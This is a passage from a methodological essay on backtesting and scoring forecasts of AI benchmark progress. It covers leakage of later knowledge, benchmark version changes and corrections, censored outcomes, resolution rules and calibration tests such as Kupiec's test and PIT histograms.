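Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine fill some of the gaps with dated captures of pages. A page captured before the forecast origin was certainly public by then. But captures are irregular, and many leaderboards load their tables with a script, so the saved page may contain a heading but no scores. Wikipedia is more dependable where it covers a benchmark, because it keeps every revision with a timestamp.

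### How later knowledge gets in

Even with good archives, a backtest can look better than the forecasts would have been. The most common cause is probably the one in the invented example, where a late result appears under an early date. Epoch AI deliberately runs older models as well as new ones and links each result to the model's release date, which is the right choice for studying long-run trends. In a backtest, though, a benchmark created in 2025 can then have scores dated 2023, and the tester fits a two-year trend at an origin where no forecaster had any data. Sorting results by the date they became public avoids this. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, apply this rule to all kinds of events. In one of their examples, the second quarter of 2026 is over by the origin of 1 July, but the first estimate of British GDP for that quarter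 appears on 13 August, so a forecast made on 1 July can't use it.

Ratings and indices are harder to clean, because adding a new model can change the numbers of old ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, because the index is one joint fit. The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now uses 59. If a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, the fit uses only the newer one. The index also uses scaling to allow for faulty problems in the old version, and forecasters at earlier origins did not know about those errors.

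Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the index's scale with two models, one of which is GPT-5, a model that did not exist at a forecast origin in 2024. To rebuild the index for that origin, a tester can refit it to the scores that were public then and fix the scale with two models that had already been released. The tester then has to put the outcome on the same scale. This takes a lot of work, but the current index values of old models cannot replace the rebuilt ones.

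Arena's ratings are also relative. For comparisons over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the rating of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measures all other models against it. This anchors the scale, but the mix of prompts and the voting rules still change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists many such changes. In October 2025, Arena tightened its definition of a coding prompt and applied it retroactively. In May 2026, it began adding votes from March to May that it had previously left out, and in July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onward. In the autumn, it redefined two measures of how well AI agents work and announced that it would backfill scores in its public datasets. A tester who uses those measures will need to separate the backfilled values from those Arena published at the time.

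The choice of benchmarks can also leak information from after the forecast origin. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet saturated and widely used. These criteria make sense for an index of current systems, but nobody in 2022 knew which of that year's new tests would still be in use in 2026. Tests that one model solved within weeks dropped out of use, and so did tests on which scores stayed flat for years. The tests that became famous are more likely to have had a long, steady climb in scores, which a fitted trend predicts well. Paleka and colleagues describe the same survivorship bias in questions drawn from news reports. After a company shuts down in early 2025, hardly anyone writes about its third-quarter revenue, so a test set will probably omit the question about that revenue, whose answer is zero. A fairer backtest takes its list of benchmarks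 from a document older than the forecast origin and keeps those that later fell out of use.

Hindsight can also influence the choice of curve. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8.2 to 15.5 points a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Data*. A tester who knows this might backtest a forecast from June 2024 using a line with a break in April. The forecast would score very well, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had only two months of data after the break, far too little to establish the new slope. Over a two-year lead time, the old and new slopes give forecasts almost 15 points apart.

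The usual defence is to choose the curve afresh at each origin, using a fixed rule and only the data from that vintage. This helps a lot, though the list of candidate curves still comes from someone who has seen the whole series. Trying many setups and reporting only the best one causes a similar problem. A method whose 90% intervals cover only 70% of outcomes still has a 15% chance of scoring nine or ten hits out of ten. If a tester tries ten such methods with independent results, there is an 80% chance that at least one looks well calibrated. Variants of a trend fit tend to succeed and fail together, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 15%.

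Testing over several separate periods also helps. Paleka and colleagues recommend it because one big event can decide many forecasts at once, making a forecaster who happened to bet on it look skilled. They stress moving the forecast origin as well as the outcome date, so that the event lies ahead in only one period. For benchmark trends, the acceleration of 2024 is one such event. A method that always predicts faster growth would look excellent from every origin in 2023.

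### Language models as forecasters

A fitted line depends only on the points it was fitted to, but a language model may have been trained on the outcome it is asked to forecast. For example, if a model released in late 2026 is asked to forecast the December 2025 record as if it were June 2025, its training data may include that record. More than a decade of such forecasts could fail to reveal the problem, because recalling results accurately and forecasting them well produce the same scores.

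Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023 instead, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. The researchers concede that this might have been a guess, since a possible meeting was already in the news in October. They advise leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, using only outcomes from after the model's release.

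A search tool can also leak later information into a rebuilt forecast. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although the institute became a subject of worldwide argument only after the pandemic began. The search engine ranks old pages using current information, so a model researching a 2023 benchmark forecast this way could get results that already put the benchmarks that later mattered at the top.

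Wang and colleagues built an environment to prevent this. It includes an offline archive of about 20.1 million news pages captured before the origin, with a ranking computed only from those pages. The model can also search the live web, but a second model first checks each page for later information without seeing the question or its answer. This second model withheld 16% of some 300,000 pages. A more thorough check of 3,087 pages found 14 that had passed despite containing later information. The origin was 1 July 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs. Without search, the best model scored 55 on a scale where always answering "50%" earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100, so memory of the outcomes was probably not a large factor.

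Forecasters can also sometimes deduce an answer just from knowing that the question has resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021 and scored in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. In one published test set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. A benchmark question such as "Will the record pass 90% before 2028?" has this flaw if a tester scores it in 2026, because by then it can only have resolved to yes. Testers can avoid the flaw by asking about the score on a fixed past date.

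One can also try to measure the leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) scores each forecast by how much it improves on what a crowd of human forecasters predicted:

$$L=(c_0-Y)^2-(P-Y)^2$$

where $c_0$ is the crowd's probability, $P$ the model's, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the crowd gave 60%, the model gave 95% and the event happened, $L$ is about 0.16. Large gains on events from before the training cutoff that vanish on later events would point to memory, although the later questions might simply be harder. The paper also draws on Hubble, which avoids that ambiguity with twin models. Their developers trained the two identically, except that one also saw documents from the benchmark, so a difference between them must come from the extra documents.

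### Live forecasts and preregistration

Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard. The tester asks about the future, waits, and scores the answers, so no result can leak because none exists yet. But with a lead time of one year, testing five forecasts for separate years takes five years, which is longer than many leading benchmarks stay useful. A backtest can cover dozens of forecast dates in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues also point out that live scores from different periods rest on different questions, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method beats last year's.

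Even with live forecasts, a forecaster can publish several and later draw attention to the one that came true, or decide only afterwards which leaderboard counts. Preregistration prevents both. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster deposits a dated, unchangeable record of the interval, target date, outcome source, code and data hash. Others can then count every forecast in the series, including those that were wrong.

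Preregistration protects a backtest less than a live forecast, because the outcomes are already known. *One Capability or Many?* set its minimum data requirements in an analysis plan and confirmed them from counts of available results before inspecting any scores. This stops a researcher from dropping inconvenient models, but someone who registers a backtest in 2026 still knows what happened in 2024. Backtests, such as the one that Pimpale and colleagues ran on 38 language models in 2025, are therefore better for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. If a method's 90% intervals miss half the outcomes even with the benefit of hindsight, there is little reason to wait for a live test. If the method passes, the forecaster can freeze it and register its next forecasts. A sharp drop in coverage after that date would suggest either that later knowledge had leaked into the backtest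 or that the trend had changed.

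## Fixing the outcome when the benchmark or its scoring changes

Naming an outcome source in advance doesn't always settle which number to score the forecast against. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 214 minutes for the same system on a larger set of tasks. An interval of 100 to 180 minutes would contain the first estimate but not the second. To test coverage, the forecaster therefore has to define the outcome as carefully as the interval.

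Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark score as

$$Y=h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\,p,r,j)+\varepsilon$$

where $\theta_{m,t}$ is the capability of model $m$ at time $t$, $b$ is the benchmark and $v$ its version. The other letters stand for the way the tester prompts and equips the model ($p$), the computing budget ($r$), the scoring procedure ($j$) and random error ($\varepsilon$). Nobody fits this equation to data. It is a list of the things that can move a score while the model stays the same.

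### New versions

When METR went from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. It re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some models were no longer available. The table gives some of the horizons in minutes.

| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
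| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Version 1.1 lowered the figures for older systems and raised them for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper, although most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Extrapolating one year from Claude Opus 4.5's figure gives about 22 hours at the old rate and 37 at the new one. If a tester scores a forecast from version 1.0 against an outcome from version 1.1, the new tasks, rather than a bad forecast, may explain a miss.

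One remedy is to convert between versions with the systems that have scores on both. On a logarithmic scale the conversion is

$$\log_2 Y_{\text{new}}=\alpha+\beta\log_2 Y_{\text{old}}$$

and $\beta=1$ would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. From seven systems, Costa estimated $\beta$ at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold gap between two systems on the old version becomes a sixteenfold gap on the new one. The ends of the interval give gaps of about 10 and 25, so a converted outcome has a good deal of uncertainty of its own. Seven systems are enough to detect a slope reliably only if it differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

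The result can also depend on the scale. Costa compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options, using six systems. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale but 1.31 in raw percentages. An analyst could conclude from the first figure that the new test only shifts all scores by about the same amount, and from the second that it spreads them out. It's safer to score the forecast on the version the forecaster used, for as long as someone still runs it, and to choose any conversion formula in advance.

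### Corrected questions

FrontierMath shows how large a correction can be. Epoch AI originally estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

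Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The corrections therefore posed little risk to a forecast of which company would lead, but they could make a forecast of the score wrong. Suppose a system solves 60% of the sound problems in the easier tiers and gets no credit for the faulty ones. With 43% of the problems in those tiers faulty, it scores 34% on the first version and should score about 60% on the second. A forecast interval of 30% to 45% for "the FrontierMath record" would contain the first score but fall about 15 points short of the second.

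Epoch AI rescales the old scores by dividing them by the share of sound problems, which would turn the 34% back into 60%. This works if the faulty problems earned no credit and, if sound, would have been as hard as the rest. A tester can check the rescaling on models scored on both versions, though Epoch AI at first supplied new scores for only some models.

Smaller corrections also matter when a benchmark has few questions. The hardest tier of FrontierMath's first version had 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the group found faults affecting two of them in January 2026. It regraded models' existing answers to one problem. It corrected the other and reran only the models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, which was worth about four points.

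### Scaffolds, budgets and failed runs

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can affect a score as much as the choice of model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI reported more than 32%, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and the two sets of problems also differed. A survey such as AI Digest's, which asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, needs to set a rule, before anyone answers, for whose run counts.

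Budgets also change over time. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, because more and more models were hitting the limit. It then reran a selection of recent, strong models. If the record rises at that point, the increase partly reflects the bigger budget. Keeping the old budget would make scores comparable over time, but the benchmark would then measure how well models work under a limit that nobody uses any more.

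Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest tier, 3 of the 48 problems still ended in connection errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

### Systems without a measurement

Many strong models have no score. METR warns readers not to assume that its page covers all of the most capable models. The last model added before the November update was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, and METR's list of unmeasured models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who treated the page as complete would have concluded that the record did not change all summer.

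Scores published after a model's release cause a related problem. On 30 November 2025, the highest horizon METR had published was just under three hours, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out that month, but METR did not add its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes until 19 December. The record for the end of November is just under three hours if scores are dated by their publication, and almost five if they are dated by the model's release. Either is a reasonable outcome, provided the forecaster fitted the trend to the same kind of date.

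Costa's audit of public evidence up to 12 August 2026 found that only seven of 62 selected systems had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) and a METR horizon. For 19 of the 27 closed systems, developers had disclosed too little to estimate compute, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a horizon in the sample. Forecasters often make predictions conditional on compute, such as a range for the horizon of the first system trained with ten times as much compute as today's largest. In most cases, nobody outside the developer could tell whether such a forecast had come true.

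The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's version 1.1 programme. By a standard measure, the results were as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. These figures describe Costa's selection, not the whole field. But when most outcomes come from one programme, a mistake in that programme can turn many hits into misses at once, and there may be no second measurement to reveal it.

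Outcomes are even harder to settle for systems that developers keep internal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A forecast about a company's best internal system may be sensible, but outsiders can't score it.

### The measured value and the true one

A published score is an estimate. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa admits in METR's note on limitations to having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's tasks are a sample from a wider population of tasks, and the true horizon is the one that Nguyen and Fithian's definition gives for that whole population. The measured horizon is what METR calculates from its sample using its chosen method.

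The choice of method affects estimates most for the strongest systems. METR's correction of March 2026, which changed estimates by up to 20%, was one example. In Barry's analysis for METR, leaving out publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did so well on a handful of public research tasks. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success also lowers the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, because failures on those tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

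Estimates of how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. METR averages only the successful attempts, although a task that someone abandons after five hours probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted such failures and got horizons 28–47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore less sensitive to these choices than forecasts of the horizon's length, though the change of task suite had changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

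A forecaster can predict either the measured value or the true one, and the two need different intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile). A few weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which made it more uncertain than Cotra's forecast for the end of the year, even though the model already existed.

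If the forecast error and the measurement error are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{forecast}}^2+\sigma_{\text{measurement}}^2}$$

On a natural-log scale, Cotra's percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.58 and METR's interval to roughly 0.64, for a combined standard deviation of 0.87. Even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated for the true horizon, the range of 15 to 40 hours would contain the *measured* horizon only about 43% of the time. The range would have to run from about 12 to 50 hours to contain it 60% of the time. A tester who ignored the measurement error would therefore wrongly judge the forecast overconfident.

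However, 0.64 is too large for a forecast of METR's next figure on an unchanged set of tasks, because it includes the variation from resampling tasks. The scatter around a trend fitted to published figures also already includes some of the run-to-run noise.

The tester can also leave the forecast unchanged and score it by the probability that the true value lies inside its interval. Had the year ended with Claude Opus 4.6 as the best system, a forecast of 15 to 40 hours would have contained about a third of the probability, so the tester could count it as a third of a hit. This treats a confidence interval as a probability distribution for the true value, which is a rough approximation. With measurements this poor, most forecasts get partial hits, and their average is weak evidence about calibration. For a routine coverage test, it's better to use the published value as the outcome and accept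 that the test concerns METR's measurements, not the true value.

Records are also biased upward because a record is the highest of several noisy measurements. If three systems had the same true horizon and independent errors of 0.64, the longest measured horizon would typically be about 70% too long. The real bias is smaller because the errors in METR's horizons are correlated between systems.

### Outcomes known only as "at least X"

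When a benchmark saturates, a tester may learn only a lower limit on the outcome, which statisticians then call censored. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and for a system above METR's 16-hour limit, one can safely conclude only that the horizon is long.

Taking the point estimate anyway is risky. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tried to measure how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning, using tasks that were mostly too easy for it, and estimated a time horizon of 150 minutes. The estimate dropped to 19 minutes when the analysis added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all.

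A censored outcome can still count against a forecast. If the horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, an interval of 6 to 12 hours is a miss. An interval of 10 to 30 hours is undecided, since the horizon could have been 20 hours or 50. Suppose that out of ten 90% intervals, seven are hits, one is a miss and two are undecided. Coverage is between 70% and 90%, and the tester should report that range. Dropping the undecided pair could hide misses by giving coverage of 7 out of 8, or 88%, which is close to the intended 90%. Those two are the cases where progress was fastest, so a forecaster who underestimates progress is most likely to have missed them.

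The forecaster and tester can also agree beforehand to record every result above the limit as "16 hours or more" and to cap the interval in the same way. The interval of 10 to 30 hours then becomes "10 hours or more". If the forecaster had put 5% of the probability below 10 hours and 5% above 30, the interval's nominal level rises from 90% to 95%. A tester who kept the 90% label would find the coverage too high and might conclude that the intervals were too wide. If the forecaster published a full distribution, the tester can use it to look up the probability of 16 hours or more.

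Adding longer tasks can replace "at least 16 hours" with a specific estimate, but that estimate is on a new scale. METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues) added longer and more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new suite, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's range. Cotra made the forecast two weeks before version 1.1 appeared, so METR has changed its tasks twice since then, and the choice of suite could decide whether the outcome falls within the forecast interval.

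### Resolution rules to state in advance

Costa recommends that every dated forecast come with a packet of information, including the benchmark version, the exact model and tools, the computing budget, and a testing procedure fixed in advance. For a coverage test, the forecaster can turn this into a short set of resolution rules. Those for the invented benchmark from the earlier sections, with its interval of 76.6% to 85.3% for next June, might read:

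1. **Quantity.** The outcome is the highest published percentage of correct answers on version 1 of the benchmark. It is not an estimate of true capability.
2. **Source.** Only scores from the benchmark owner's own runs count. Developers' figures do not, even if they are higher.
3. **Systems.** The public must be able to use the system by 30 June. Previews for selected customers don't qualify.
4. **Settings.** The owner's standard scaffold and budget on the forecast date apply. If a system has several scores under those settings, the highest counts. Questions that end in connection errors count as wrong.
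5. **Dates.** The owner must publish the score by 31 August. This leaves two months for evaluating systems released in June, and the tester ignores anything later.
6. **Corrections.** The tester takes the figures as they stand on 31 August, saves a copy of the table, and doesn't reopen the result if the owner corrects it afterwards.
7. **New versions.** If the owner stops running version 1, the tester converts version 2 scores with a formula named in the forecast, provided at least ten systems have scores on both. Otherwise the forecast is void.
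8. **Ceiling.** If the owner declares scores above some level unreliable, a higher result counts as "at least" that level. The tester reports coverage as a range if this leaves the forecast undecided.

The choice of ten systems in rule 7 is a judgement, and Costa's calculations suggest that even ten would give an imprecise conversion. Rule 7 can also bias the test, because owners tend to replace a benchmark when scores have risen quickly. If the void forecasts are mostly the ones that fast progress would have proved wrong, the remaining ones will make the forecaster look better calibrated than they were. The tester should therefore publish the number of void forecasts next to the coverage, with the last available score for each void forecast.

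## Counting hits and locating outcomes within the forecast distribution

Once the outcomes are known, the tester can count how many intervals contained them. If three of a forecaster's five 90% intervals contained the outcome, coverage was 60%, but a well-calibrated forecaster could get that result by chance. The tests in this section calculate how likely that is. They assume the outcomes are independent, which benchmark results seldom are, so they tend to overstate the evidence.

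### Three hits in five

If each interval has a probability $c$ of containing its outcome, the chance of $h$ hits or fewer in $n$ forecasts is

$$P(H\le h)=\sum_{k=0}^{h}\binom{n}{k}c^k(1-c)^{n-k}$$

For 90% intervals, the chance of five hits in five is $0.9^5$, or 59.0%, and the chance of exactly four is $5\times0.9^4\times0.1$, or 32.8%. The chance of three or fewer is therefore 8%, compared with 26% for 80% intervals and 81% for 50% intervals. Three hits in five is slightly better than expected for 50% intervals, unremarkable for 80% intervals and mildly suspicious for 90% intervals.

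By convention, statisticians reject a claimed coverage if it would produce results at least as bad less than 5% of the time, so 8% is too high to reject the claim. But passing the test is no evidence that the intervals are good. The chance of exactly three hits is 7.3% if the true coverage is 90% and 34.6% if it is 60%, so the result supports 60% over 90% by a factor of almost five.

Five forecasts are too few to show that 90% intervals are too wide, because a well-calibrated forecaster gets hits on all five more often than not. That forecaster's chance of an unbroken run of hits first falls below 5% at 29 forecasts.

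### Kupiec's test and runs of misses

Much of the theory of testing intervals comes from banking. A bank's value-at-risk is a loss that it expects to exceed on a small share of days, such as 1%, which makes it an interval with one open end. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the rules that took effect for American banks that year. Regulators count the days out of the last 250 on which the bank lost more than its estimate. They accept up to four, demand more capital as the count rises from five, and treat a model with ten or more as inaccurate. An accurate model would average 2.5 such days, but it would still have five or more about 11% of the time.

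The standard test of such counts comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Let $x$ be the number of misses in $n$ forecasts, $\hat\pi=x/n$ the observed miss rate and $p$ the promised one, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The test compares how well the two rates explain the data:

$$LR_{uc}=2\ln\frac{\hat\pi^{\,x}(1-\hat\pi)^{n-x}}{p^{\,x}(1-p)^{n-x}}$$

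The subscript stands for "unconditional coverage", which is coverage over the whole set. If the stated rate is right and $n$ is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Three hits in five gives a statistic of 3.11. The probability of a value at least that large is 7.8%, which is very close to the exact answer.

That agreement is partly luck. When there are no misses, the formula reduces to $-2n\ln(1-p)$, according to documentation from the software company MathWorks. For 90% intervals, this passes 3.84 after 19 straight hits, so the test would reject the intervals as too wide, although a well-calibrated forecaster has a 14% chance of such a run. With few forecasts, the exact binomial sum is better.

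Neither calculation takes account of the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only overall coverage, and proposed a test for misses that come in clusters. The tester puts the forecasts in order of time and counts the transitions. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of hits followed by a miss, $n_{11}$ the number of misses followed by another miss, and so on. Let $\pi_{01}$ be the share of hits that a miss follows, $\pi_{11}$ the share of misses that another miss follows, and $\pi$ the overall miss rate. Then

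$$LR_{ind}=2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

If a miss is as likely after a hit as after a miss, this statistic also exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, $LR_{cc}=LR_{uc}+LR_{ind}$, whose 5% threshold is 5.99.

Take 21 monthly forecasts, each a month ahead, with 90% intervals. The first has no predecessor, so the test uses the other 20. Suppose four of these miss, one straight after another in the middle of the series. Kupiec's statistic is 1.78, so coverage of 80% passes. But a miss followed only one of 16 hits and three of four misses, which makes $LR_{ind}$ 8.04. Clustering that strong would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The joint statistic of 9.81 also fails. If the same four misses had been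 scattered, with no two adjacent, $LR_{ind}$ would have been 2.0 and all three tests would have passed. (When no miss follows a miss, the terms with $\pi_{11}$ drop out of the formula.)

On a benchmark, a run of misses on the same side suggests a trend break that the fitted curve does not yet reflect. However, forecasts issued every six months and looking a year ahead overlap, so their misses will cluster even if the forecasts are perfect. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, suggest splitting such a series. Here, the tester would assess the June and December forecasts separately, each at a 2.5% threshold instead of 5%.

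Christoffersen's test can overlook looser clusters, such as misses separated by single hits. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, therefore examine the gaps between misses. With good 90% intervals the gaps average ten forecasts, and the chance that the next forecast misses is the same however long ago the last miss was. They let that chance vary with the time $D$ since the last miss as

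$$\lambda(D)=a^b\,b\,D^{\,b-1}$$

and test whether $b=1$, which makes it constant. A value below 1 means too many very short gaps and too many very long ones. Their motivating example is a set of six large American banks that exceeded their loss estimates less often than promised. A simple count would have made the banks look cautious, but the excess losses were large and appeared to come close together, both in time and across banks.

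### PIT values

Counting hits at one nominal level does not show whether a forecast is calibrated at other levels. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in England at the local level* reports that, for forecasts 14 days ahead, the 50% intervals from an average of several models covered 46% of outcomes, which is nearly right, but the 90% intervals covered only 76%.

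A forecast published as a whole distribution can be checked at every level at once. The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability that the forecast gave to results at or below the actual outcome. It equals $F(y)$, where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ is the outcome. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one above the top of the central 90% interval has a value over 0.95.

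If the forecast distribution is right, the PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since for any $u$ in that range

$$P\big(F(Y)\le u\big)=P\big(Y\le F^{-1}(u)\big)=u$$

30% of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 30th percentiles. Diebold and colleagues proved that when one-step-ahead forecasts are correct, their PIT values are also independent of each other, even if the distribution changes every time. A tester can therefore pool forecasts for different benchmarks, even if their centres and widths differ.

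The table shows ten invented forecasts, each a normal distribution for the record score on a different benchmark. The gap is the record minus the forecast's centre, measured in standard deviations. The PIT value is the standard normal cumulative probability at that gap.

| Benchmark | Centre | Standard deviation | Record | Gap | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
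| B | 62% | 3 | 68% | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| C | 55% | 5 | 54% | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 37% | 1.75 | 0.96 |
| E | 71% | 3 | 74% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| F | 48% | 4 | 51% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| G | 25% | 5 | 36% | 2.20 | 0.99 |
| H | 66% | 4 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| I | 58% | 4 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| J | 80% | 2 | 79% | −0.50 | 0.31 |

The 90% intervals extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so B, D and G are misses and coverage is 70%. A well-calibrated forecaster would have three or more misses in ten forecasts 7% of the time. The PIT values are clearer evidence of miscalibration. Diebold and colleagues note that the sum of $m$ of them should lie within $m/2\pm1.96\sqrt{m/12}$ about 95% of the time, which for ten forecasts is 3.2 to 6.8. Here the sum is 7.45, and a well-calibrated forecaster would get a sum that far from 5 less than 1% of the time. The two results differ because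 the sum also reflects near-misses, such as E and I, which a hit count ignores.

With more forecasts, the tester can draw a histogram of the PIT values, which should be roughly flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read departures from that:

- A U-shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, usually means that the distributions are too narrow.
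- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope means that they are biased. If the bars rise to the right, the outcomes came in higher than the forecasts.

They find 10 or 20 bars adequate for large samples. For small samples, they prefer to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the diagonal that perfect forecasts would follow.

A forecast of next month's record score may give a 40% probability to no new record. If none comes, any PIT value from 0 to 0.4 would fit, and the usual solution is to draw one at random from that range. The same method works for an outcome known only as "at least 16 hours", provided that the forecast treats all outcomes of 16 hours or more as a single result.

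Many forecasters publish only a few percentiles. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course in which students forecast a share index, temperatures and wind speeds by submitting five percentiles: the 2.5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 97.5th. This format would suit benchmark forecasts too. The five percentiles divide the possible results into six ranges, enough for a coarse PIT histogram. If the forecasts are calibrated, these ranges should contain 2.5%, 22.5%, 25%, 25%, 22.5% and 2.5% of outcomes.

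### Centred too low or too narrow

Low coverage can come from intervals that are in the wrong place or too narrow. Comparing the ten forecasts above with a second invented set shows the difference. The second set has PIT values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.13, 0.22, 0.46, 0.58, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.98, and both sets have 70% coverage at the 90% level.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Misses below the interval | 0 | 2 |
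| Misses above the interval | 3 | 1 |
| PIT values from 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean PIT value (0.5 if calibrated) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared distance from 0.5 (0.083 if calibrated) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

If forecasts are calibrated, 5% of outcomes should fall above a central 90% interval and 5% below it. In the first set, all three outcomes outside the interval were above it. The chance of three or more on that side would be about 1% if the forecasts were calibrated, or 2% if the tester did not choose the side in advance. The PIT values are concentrated towards 1, so the forecasts were too low. In the second set, outcomes fell outside the interval on both sides, and the PIT values are concentrated near 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, so the forecasts were about right on average but too narrow.

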